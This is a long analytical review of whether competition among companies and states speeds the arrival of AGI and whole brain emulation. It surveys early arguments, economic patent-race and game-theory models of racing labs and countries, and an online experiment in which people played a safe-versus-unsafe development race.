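# Competitive Pressure and the Pace of AGI and Brain Emulation: The Evidence

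## The claim and what would count as evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Whole brain emulation is a computer model that copies a particular brain's structure and causal workings closely enough to reproduce its function. Several large companies are trying to build AGI, governments increasingly treat it as a matter of national power, and a much smaller group of neuroscientists and engineers is working towards emulation. Many writers think competition among these groups makes the technologies arrive sooner. The historian Niall Ferguson makes a version of this claim about AI in an abstract that the Hoover Institution published in June 2026. He says there are two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and that the only constraints on them are financial and physical.

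If competition does speed up the development of AGI and brain emulation, less competition would mean they arrive later. The length of the delay is harder to estimate and could be anything from weeks to decades.

### Terms

AGI has no agreed test. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) call the term a "constantly moving goalpost" and try to define it by comparison with a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and weight them equally. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Other definitions are based on tasks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) lets each contributor define the term, and finds that most definitions describe a system that performs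 valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range and with some autonomy. The choice of definition matters for any claim about speed, because comparing progress under more and less rivalry requires the same definition of AGI in both cases.

A brain emulation has to produce the same outputs as a brain through the same internal causes, whereas a simulation only has to match the outputs. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would draw on the memory trace, or report that there isn't one. Building an emulation means recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running a model that fits both. Zanichelli and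 colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on this.

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the best available level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Much of what these labs buy is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which summarises a review by over 100 experts, attributes recent progress to more compute, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets. Labs can buy compute directly, but spending money is a less reliable way to get better algorithms.

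In a race, each party speeds up because it expects to gain by arriving before the others, or to lose by arriving after them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly describes the AI race as driven by nations and corporations that feel they must build quickly to survive. The definition depends on expectations, so two labs that move fast only because customers pay for better models are not racing. A government that wrongly believes a rival is close may speed up just as it would if the belief were true.

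Whether the United States and China are racing at all is disputed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes critics who regard the US-China race as largely a fiction of Western rhetoric and think the real race to AGI is among American companies. It also reproduces a press account in which China kept coming up in private conversations with President Biden's senior officials. Even if the critics are right about Chinese intentions, American policy may have responded to a Chinese threat that officials believed in. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) assesses the risks of a race narrative as well as those of an actual race.

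### Early statements of the claim

Some of the earliest arguments were about whether anyone could stop the technology, not how fast it would come. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that every advance in automation brings a compelling competitive advantage, and that a ban merely ensures that "someone else will get them first". Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, reports the same reply to proposals for slowing AI by regulation, and discusses both programs designed from scratch and emulations of human brains. If this reply is correct, one country can't stop the technology alone. That doesn't show that development will be fast, because a world of many unhurried developers would also be hard to stop.

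Mark Gubrud came closer to a claim about speed in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). The paper is mostly about molecular manufacturing, meaning machines that assemble products atom by atom and can copy themselves, though Gubrud thought advanced AI alone could lead to much the same dilemmas. Nobody was close to building such machines in 1997, so no race had begun. Gubrud expected one to begin once the goal was within reach of "a five-year effort". He also guessed that building them earlier would cost steeply more, so the United States would have to pay a great deal for a lead of a few years, and countries that could not afford a crash programme might still arrive soon after. That is a claim about diminishing returns as much as about acceleration. Most of the paper concerns a different arms race, the build-up of weapons after the technology exists, which has no bearing on when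 it arrives.

In an extended abstract posted in 2011, Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong explained why a state might seek even a short lead in AI. Their argument depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress accelerates sharply. A state might launch an "AI Manhattan Project" to get a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, then use that time to set off the explosion. A rival only months behind could end up many technological generations behind. As a precedent for such a lead, they cited the gaps between the first nuclear tests of the first five nuclear powers, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If leaders accept this reasoning, the first-mover advantage (the extra profit, power or security from arriving first) is enormous, and so is the incentive to hurry. Both are much weaker if AI improves gradually or if advances leak quickly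 to followers.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), list economic incentive and first-mover incentives among the things that could accelerate AI. Only the first-mover incentive depends on rivals, because a company with no competitors would still want to sell machines that do human work cheaply. Muehlhauser and Salamon also treat brain emulation as the more predictable route to machine intelligence. If they are right, and someone wants to get there first, money may speed up emulation more easily than AI.

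All these arguments reason from incentives. None of them measures how much time rivalry saves.

### From high stakes to an earlier date

The usual argument has four steps, each of which can fail to lead to the next. A company or government comes to believe that a great deal depends on developing the technology first, so it commits more money and people than it otherwise would. Research then speeds up, and the technology arrives earlier.

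High stakes attract funding only if the people who control budgets believe in them. Gubrud expected that, without a compelling threat, sceptics would prevail and nanotechnology research would have to be justified by immediate payoffs. AI looked similar for a while. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, observed that no AI lab had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies each spent over $10 billion a year on research and development. That was before the present investment boom, but even now some of the money would surely come without any race, since investors also fund products that sell.

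Whether money then speeds up research depends on the state of the science. Levin and Maas describe this in terms of a problem's "surface area", meaning how readily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend it on. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem into parts, such as isotope separation and metallurgy, that engineers could work on in parallel. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of American GDP at their peak, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year when Levin and Maas wrote. They imagine a comparable effort to build AGI shortening the time needed from more than a decade to between three and a half and eight years.

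A sprint can also start too early. The Strategic Computing Initiative, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 trying to build something like AGI, and Levin and Maas judge that DARPA was wrong about how close it was. They also consider it possible that AGI depends on one last theoretical discovery that no amount of parallel engineering would speed up. In that case, rivals could spend heavily for years with little to show for it.

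The supply of researchers is a further limit. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh note that industry research groups compete for a limited pool of talented researchers. When one lab hires a researcher from another at twice the salary, spending rises but the number of researchers doesn't. Higher pay may draw new people into the field, but training them takes years. Duplication has a similar effect, since two labs that secretly run the same failed experiment both pay to learn the same thing. Rival teams can still be useful, because they may also try different methods, and one may work where the other doesn't.

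Secrecy slows progress more directly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that competing teams would not share insights about how to control AI. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, replied that they would not share insights about capability either, so a race that harms safety in this way also slows itself down. Tomasik thought that arms races generally speed up innovation but found the net effect of reduced sharing unclear. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the trade-off with illustrative numbers. Its global competition scenario assumes a research-effort factor of 1.2, for the extra resources that rivalry mobilises, and a one-year delay in the spread of advances. AGI arrives after about nine years, sooner than in the other scenarios, but the step from there to superintelligence takes about 4.4 years, longer than in an open research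 ecosystem. Because the 1.2 is an assumption, the result doesn't measure how much effort real rivalry adds, but it does show that competition might bring AGI sooner and still lengthen the step to superintelligence.

Haste can also cause delays. Shulman and Armstrong point out that giving AI systems more computing power would speed up progress but make detailed human supervision infeasible. A serious accident could lead to investigations or a halt, and a rushed design could commit a lab to an approach it later has to abandon. Whether such setbacks cancel out the time haste saves depends on how often they happen and how long they last.

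The available money also leaves some bottlenecks in place. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain emulation models are short of data, and that datasets recording both the activity and the wiring of the same individual are exceptionally rare. Faster chips would do little to fix this. Funding for laboratories and new instruments might help, but only after researchers had done the slow work of making the measurements.

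Rivalry also saves less time if it begins to matter later. Suppose that a technology would take ten more years without rivalry, and that rivalry makes research 25% faster. If the race starts at once, the technology arrives in eight years, which saves two. If the race starts when half the work is done, the remaining five years of work take four, which saves only one. These numbers are invented, but anyone who expects a race to begin late, as Gubrud did, must assume a much larger acceleration to get the same saving.

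### The missing comparison

The claim that rivalry brought a technology forward means that the technology arrived earlier than it would have with less rivalry and everything else the same. Nobody can observe that alternative, and what did happen is misleading by itself. Suppose a discovery makes AGI look feasible, so investors back new labs, governments take notice, and rivalry grows. The same discovery also makes the next results easier to get. Rivalry and progress would then rise together even if the rivals had no effect on each other's pace.

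Levin and Maas in effect relied on this common cause when they read the low spending of 2020 as evidence that informed people did not think AGI was within reach. By the same reasoning, heavy spending and a crowd of competitors are evidence that informed people think it is. If competitors gather where progress is about to be fast anyway, their presence doesn't show that they caused the progress. Progress may also cause competition, since a striking result from one lab can bring others into the field.

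"Less rivalry" also needs a definition. It could mean fewer labs, the same labs sharing their results, or the same labs with less to gain from being first. If one of five frontier labs closed, its chips and researchers might go to the other four, which could leave total research effort nearly unchanged, or they might leave AI altogether, which would reduce it. Counting participants doesn't settle which would happen. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, but that count doesn't show how many would have slowed down if the others had closed.

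Much of the confusion in this debate comes from three claims that are often supported with each other's evidence. The claims are that competition raises spending, that it makes the technology arrive sooner, and that it reduces caution. Spending can rise without making the technology arrive sooner if the money goes to salaries or duplicated experiments. Caution can also fall without changing the arrival date. A lab that cuts a month of testing releases its model a month earlier, but the capability existed before testing began. Miles Brundage's essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues argues that corner-cutting is already observable among AI companies. If so, that supports the claim about caution but doesn't settle whether competition makes AGI arrive sooner.

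The claims connect in places. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* holds that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. If so, a reckless developer could gain time without spending more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a formal model in which racing labs develop faster than coordinated ones. Both claims need checking against what labs and governments actually do.

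Economic models and experiments with human players can isolate the effect of rivalry, but only in an assumed or staged research process. Real-world evidence can show whether the pace of research changed when rivalry did, but it can rarely show that nothing else changed at the same time. This evidence includes past races, supercomputer rankings, budgets, company records, measured AI progress, episodes of secrecy or slowdown, and the separate history of brain emulation.

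## Economic models of rival companies and rival states

Economists' basic model of a race for new technology is the patent race, in which several firms pursue the same invention and the first to succeed takes the whole reward. In *Market Structure And Innovation*, Loury (1979) assumes that each firm pays for its research at the start. A firm that spends more has a higher hazard rate, which is the chance of success per unit of time given that it hasn't yet succeeded, but the date of success is still random.

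If the firms' chances of success are independent, their hazard rates add up, so the first success is expected sooner with several firms than with one, even if none of them works any faster. For a firm with a hazard rate of 10% a year, the expected time to success is 1/0.10 = 10 years. Three such firms have a combined rate of 30% a year, so the expected time to the first success is 1/0.30 ≈ 3.3 years.

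Rivals can also lead each lab to invest more or less, depending on whether it pays for research up front or as the work continues. Loury found that once at least two firms compete, each invests less up front as others join, because it is less likely to recover the money. The first success still comes earlier, because the newcomers raise the combined rate of success by more than the other firms' cuts lower it. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, added a running cost that every firm pays until one succeeds. Each firm then invests more as rivals join, because a rival's early success would end everyone's spending, so competition lowers a firm's expected costs as well as its expected reward.

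A worked example gives a sense of the sizes. Suppose that quadrupling a lab's spending doubles its hazard rate, that labs discount the future at 5% a year, and that a lone lab would choose a rate of 10%. Solving each model for the labs' best level of spending gives these expected waits for the first success:

| Number of labs | Every lab keeps a 10% rate | Labs pay at the start (Loury) | Labs pay as they go (Lee and Wilde) |
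|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 3.3 years | 3.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 1.0 year | 1.6 years | 0.5 years |

AI labs pay in both ways, committing money to data centres in advance and paying salaries and electricity bills month by month. In both models, the first success comes sooner when there are more labs. Most of the effect in the table comes from the number of attempts, and changes in effort increase or reduce it by a smaller amount.

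The assumption of independence matters a great deal here. Three labs that train similar models on similar data, or that all lack the same idea, don't make three separate attempts. If they would all succeed or fail together, the extra two save no time. The exponential form also means that a lab is no closer to success in its twentieth year than in its first, which poorly describes a field where each model builds on the last. Economists have studied races in which firms can watch each other's progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists leapfrogging and the discouragement of laggards among the effects these studies found. A lab that falls far behind may give up, and the leader then has less reason to hurry.

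### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

The patent-race result also depends on where the new labs' money comes from. In the example above, three labs have three times the funding opportunities of one, but a new lab may get its chips and researchers mainly from existing labs.

Suppose that a lab with resources R has a hazard rate proportional to R^b. The exponent b measures returns to scale. Doubling a lab's resources doubles its rate if b = 1, less than doubles it if b is below 1, and more than doubles it if b is above 1. If N labs share R equally, each has a rate proportional to (R/N)^b, and their total rate is proportional to N × (R/N)^b = N^(1−b) × R^b. Splitting the resources therefore multiplies the total rate by N^(1−b) compared with a single lab.

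When three labs divide the same resources and b = 0.5, the factor is about 1.73, and a ten-year wait falls to 5.8 years. With b = 1, the wait stays at ten years. With b = 1.5, the factor is about 0.58, and the wait grows to 17.3 years.

People in one large organisation get in each other's way and tend to back the same approach, which pushes b below 1. But a frontier training run needs a very large number of chips in one place, so a lab with a third of the chips may make less than a third of the progress, which pushes b above 1. Loury's model allows for both, with increasing returns up to a certain firm size and diminishing returns after that. On this view, breaking up one enormous lab could bring AGI sooner, but spreading the same chips over fifty start-ups would delay it.

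### How fast three labs would race

Neither calculation includes any reason for a lab to hold back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, adds one, a catastrophe that would ruin every lab at once. The model covers only a late stage of development, which Gan calls the takeoff period. This stage begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

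In Gan's model, each lab chooses a fixed research share, the fraction of its compute that goes to making stronger models. A higher share gets the lab through the takeoff period sooner but leaves less time for safety research to build up before each new level of capability, so the chance of catastrophe rises in the main calibration. Gan measures this trade-off by "the value of a month", which is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard of catastrophe. A value of 1% a month means the hazard falls by 0.01.

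How large that value must be before a lab accepts the delay depends on what a month's lead is worth. For one of three evenly matched labs, it is worth 2.75% of the lab's expected stake in the industry. Receiving the payoff a month earlier accounts for 0.25%, the monthly discount rate (r). The other 2.5% comes from better odds of commercial leadership. With a contest strength of k = 0.075, each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^0.075, or about 1.08, and a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that starts with a one-third chance of leadership therefore gains about 1.7 percentage points from one month. The prize for leadership is half of the industry's total value (p = 0.5), so that gain is worth about 0.83% of the whole industry, or 2.5% of the lab's one-third stake.

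Against this, the lab sets the danger that its speed adds. Its own models account for only a third of the industry's hazard, so it counts only a third of the value of a month. It stops speeding up when that third equals 2.75%, which happens when the value of a month is 8.25%. For N labs the general condition is

value of a month = Nr + k(N − 1)p.

With three labs (N = 3), the term Nr is 0.75% and the contest term is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%. The total is 8.25% a month, which Gan rounds to 8.3%. If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, no lab gains a lead, one of them wins the prize whatever the pace, and together they bear all of the danger. They then accept another month of delay whenever its benefit exceeds r, which is 0.25%. Racing labs wait only if the benefit exceeds 8.25%, a threshold 33 times as high.

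Gan then converts these hurdles into research shares and dates:

| Arrangement | Research share | Takeoff period |
|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months |

The takeoff period is 51 months shorter when labs race than under a common rule. Part of the difference comes from the prize, and part comes from each lab ignoring the danger it imposes on the others, which separate labs would do even if none cared about winning. Removing the prize first lengthens the takeoff period by 37 months. If each lab instead first had to count all the danger from its own research, labs would choose a share of 3.1%, which by Gan's formula for arrival dates gives a takeoff period of about 37 months. Removing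 the prize after that adds another 32 months. In either order, the prize accounts for roughly two-thirds of the difference.

In the model, cutting the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 to 22.1 months. The effect is small because installed compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so a lab that waits has far more compute when it reaches the harder stages, and because quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. Gan treats compute growth as given. If rivalry is part of the reason companies build so many data centres, less rivalry would slow that growth too, and the delay would be longer than the table shows.

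The comparison between two, three and four labs needs care for a similar reason, because each lab added to the model brings its own stock of compute. Dividing a fixed stock among more labs would have a different effect. By the same formula, one lab with the compute of all three and a 50% research share would finish in about 12.5 months, since the model has no element of chance and separate attempts bring no benefit. But a lone lab, with no rival to beat, would choose a much lower share. The finding that labs race harder as their number grows also depends on how Gan counts danger. If each new lab adds its own hazard, instead of taking a share of a fixed total, research shares can fall as labs join.

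### What the 18 months can prove

The 18 months are an input that Gan took, along with a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the 50% research share, then chose the contest strength that makes three racing labs pick that share. The model explains how labs could end up racing that fast, but it doesn't measure how fast real labs race or how strongly real markets reward a lead.

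The fitting procedure also attributes to the contest any reason for hurrying that the model leaves out. Discounting and the uncounted danger together justify a hurdle of only 0.75% a month, but the imposed research share requires 8.3%, and Gan attributes the whole difference to the prize. Real labs may also hurry because better models bring in revenue, because their staff want to see the result, or because their leaders think the danger is small. The labs' payoff in the model excludes revenue from customers, which helps explain why labs without a contest would put a third of 1% of their compute into research.

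The results depend most on the assumed probability of catastrophe. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. Labs without a contest then choose a research share of 5.2%, and labs under a common rule choose 0.72%. The arrival formula gives takeoff periods of about 33 and 48 months for those shares, so the prize shortens the takeoff by 15 months instead of 37. Below a probability of about 11.8% the fit fails, because labs would exceed the 50% share even without a contest. At 10%, for example, one more month of delay at that share is worth only 0.63%, less than the 0.75% that labs require before the prize is counted. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10% for catastrophe, although a figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate. In this model, a lab leader whose estimate was close to the researchers' median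 would go fast even without a prize for winning.

The fit also fails when the full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so a lab that hurries spends less time exposed to it. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals choose 50% would do better either by slowing almost to zero or by racing at the limit, and no contest strength makes 50% its best choice. Nine months is a realistic case, because the median forecasts Gan cites for this period run from 9 to 18 months. If the contest strength stays at 0.075, labs facing a nine-month takeoff race at the 95% limit and finish in seven months. Rivalry still speeds labs up in that version, but the precise figures no longer hold.

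### Rivals that trade safety for speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm moves resources from safety to speed, and total speed rises.

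This effect is separate from returns to scale, and the two can work against each other. If one firm alone would put 60% of its resources into speed, and three competing firms would each put in 90%, the split-pool factor becomes 3^(1−b) × 1.5^b. With b = 1, a ten-year wait falls to 6.7 years. With b = 1.5, it falls only to 9.4 years, because the loss of scale cancels nearly all of the gain. A firm that would spend only 5% on safety without rivals can't gain much speed by cutting that to zero, so rivalry saves a lot of time this way only if firms under less pressure would spend much more than 5% on safety.

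Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more resources per firm always bring forward the expected arrival of AGI, whatever their effect on risk. This holds wherever the money comes from, even if it would have come without a race. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account of the work from the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A race therefore doesn't require large rewards, and a firm may race to build something it would prefer nobody built.

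Fudenberg and Koh reach a less one-sided result by letting two firms react to each other over time. Each firm can develop at any speed from zero to a maximum of one, at no direct cost. A safety threshold, which might stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g, which is less than one. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β.

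The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Below the lower cutoff, the firms race and can't sustain a slower pace. Above the higher one, always racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable. In one illustration, Fudenberg and Koh set α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0. A hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. In their example, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing, gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start.

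The model also limits how much time racing can save, and that limit is lower when safety research keeps up well. Firms that pace move at the speed of the safety threshold, so if g = 0.5, they take twice as long as racing firms to gain the same capability from the same starting point. If g = 0.9, they take only 11% longer.

Suppose that a single firm had the field to itself, that its profit also grew at rate α, and that the hazard was constant above the threshold. It would choose racing over pacing whenever the hazard was below (1 − g)α, the same cutoff below which two rivals can get stuck in a race. So removing the competitor would not slow this firm down, and between the cutoffs the monopolist would go faster than two rivals who had managed to restrain each other. The fast pace in this model comes from how much a firm earns by improving its own product. Rivals who coordinate would go slower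 because part of what each gains comes out of the other's profit, and together they take that loss into account.

Restraint between rival firms depends on each noticing when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats builds a larger lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint collapses if the delay before a rival notices exceeds a certain length. This delay stops being a problem only when the danger is high enough.

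### Rival states

Governments, unlike companies, may value a lead for security as well as profit. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the policy research organisation RAND, models a race between two equal countries. Each country picks a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of a less controlled AGI.

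Suppose first that the rival stays at the baseline. Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and pays c. If the rival accelerates, both countries will pay c in any case, so matching it brings the same gain at no extra cost. Accelerating is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does as long as

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

That makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate and end up worse off than if neither had. If c is larger than the left-hand side, the game becomes a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what it expects the other to do.

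Invented payoffs make the difference visible. Let A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, so that accelerating alone is worth 0.25 × 80 = 20 before costs. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Own pace and rival's pace | Shared cost c = 10 | Shared cost c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated against baseline | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline against accelerated | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerated | 50 | 30 |

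With a cost of 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. With a cost of 30, it prefers the baseline if it trusts its rival to do the same (a payoff of 60 rather than 50), but still accelerates if it doesn't (30 rather than 10).

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Call q the chance that a round ends without AGI. In each such round a country earns an interim return from ordinary AI progress: C if both keep to the baseline, D if both accelerate, and F if it accelerates alone. If each country commits to one pace for the whole game, mutual restraint is stable when

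[(1 − q)/q] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

With the numbers above and c = 10, the second bracket is 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds as long as the baseline earns at least about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the difference must exceed 10.

Threats make restraint easier. Under a "grim trigger", both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. The condition becomes

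c + [q/(1 − q)] × (C − D) > (1 − q)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + q(F − D).

If the interim returns are all equal, this condition reduces to c > (1 − q)(0.5 − x)(A − B). With a 10% chance of arrival per round, the right-hand side is 2, so a cost of 10 easily meets the condition. The same costs and prizes that made acceleration unavoidable in a single decision can therefore support restraint when AGI still looks distant, if each country can see what the other does. At a 50% chance per round, the right-hand side rises to 10, which only equals the cost, and restraint breaks down. Governments should find restraint hardest to maintain when they believe AGI is close.

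In this model, the chance that AGI arrives in each round is the same whatever pace the countries choose, so racing doesn't bring it sooner. Accelerating does change which country gets there first and how dangerous the result is. For the arrival date to depend on the countries' choices, the model would need a further assumption about how much acceleration raises the chance of arrival, which can't be derived from the game theory. An increase from 10% to 15% a round, for instance, would cut the expected wait from 10 rounds to 6.7.

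The incentive to accelerate depends heavily on A − B, which is how much better it is to be first than second. Another RAND report describes two views of how long an early lead in AGI would last. One is that rivals will invest, imitate and catch up, as they did with earlier technologies, though it is unclear how quickly. The other is that AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that let a leader stay ahead permanently. If followers catch up within a few years, A − B may be small enough that even a modest shared danger turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

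### Whether the racers are right to race

All the models in this section assume that the players understand their own interests. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether this holds for AI. The fact that many people are trying to build AI quickly doesn't show that speed is good for them, even selfishly. Grace compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

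Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue for the same conclusion at greater length in *Against racing to AGI*. They reconstruct the argument for racing from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it can dominate everyone else, a nation's security depends on who controls it, and some other country is racing or likely to race. People who believe there is a race see this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country does best if it races alone and worst if only its rival races.

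Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the ranking of those outcomes. They argue that racing raises the risk that developers lose control of AGI and gives rivals a reason to start a preventive war, and that the likely winner is exposed to both dangers. Winning may also be worth less than it appears, because the first country to build AGI may not be able to dominate the others. If these losses are large enough, a country does better when nobody races than when it races alone. The race then becomes the coordination game that Abraham and colleagues describe for a high shared cost, in which accelerating is not always the best response to a rival.

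Supporters of racing have replies that don't depend on beating anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves list two, which would apply even if there were only one developer. If AGI would cure diseases and raise incomes, it is better to have it earlier. And if researchers can learn to control advanced AI only by studying it, slowing down also delays the research that is supposed to justify waiting. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster route to AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable. She sees much of the danger in a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge what their rivals have.

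Grace's distinction matters more for policy than for the immediate pace, since mistaken beliefs can drive a race just as true ones can. But a race based on mistaken beliefs could slow down if its leaders changed their minds about the prize or the danger, even if every rival remained. A true prisoner's dilemma would continue until something changed the payoffs or made an agreement enforceable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country that starts racing makes its opponent more likely to race.

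## Experiments in which people play a development race

The models in the previous section show what a calculating player would do. In laboratory games, experimenters put people in similar positions, pay them according to the result, and record their choices. These games can show whether rivalry makes people spend more or take more risks, but the experimenters still decide how much progress each choice brings.

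### Safe and Unsafe steps

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the experiment that most closely matches an AI race, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them at random, and asked each to act as a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Each player then saw the other's choice and who was ahead.

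The game lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only players who won or tied risked a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

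The cap changes what a sensible player should do. These are one player's average earnings, in units, if both players stick to a single choice throughout:

| Own choice and rival's choice | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

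With a 10% cap, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. With the higher caps, a player restricted to these two strategies does best by matching the rival, as in the coordination game that Abraham and colleagues describe for countries facing a high shared cost. But players could also mix Safe and Unsafe rounds, which gives them a reason to play Unsafe even against a rival who always plays Safe. One Unsafe round is enough to beat that rival by half a step. In a nine-round game with a 60% cap, that round carries only a 6.7% risk of a setback, so the player earns about 103 units on average instead of 59.

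### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported none of them. They had expected players to choose Safe more often with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. With 105 people in one group and 136 in the other, the study could have missed a small difference, but probably not a large one.

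They had also expected people's general attitude to risk to affect their choices in the race. Before it began, each participant picked one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a certain payment to an even chance of almost nothing or a large sum. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

The researchers added the 10% cap after noticing that players were not behaving as the original model predicted. Unsafe play was higher in that group, at 64%, and the difference from each of the other groups is statistically significant. The cap may not explain the difference, however, because each group played on different dates, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. When the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the cap has no clear effect on choices after the first round.

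Players may have paid little attention to the size of the risk. They had all passed a comprehension test, yet with a 90% cap, they chose more than half the time the option that could make them lose everything. Some may have wanted to win more than they wanted the money, but we can't tell from their choices alone.

### Copying a rival

After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient is 0.607, so the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high (e^0.607). A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time. This estimate applies to a player whose own last choice was Safe and whose position in the race was average.

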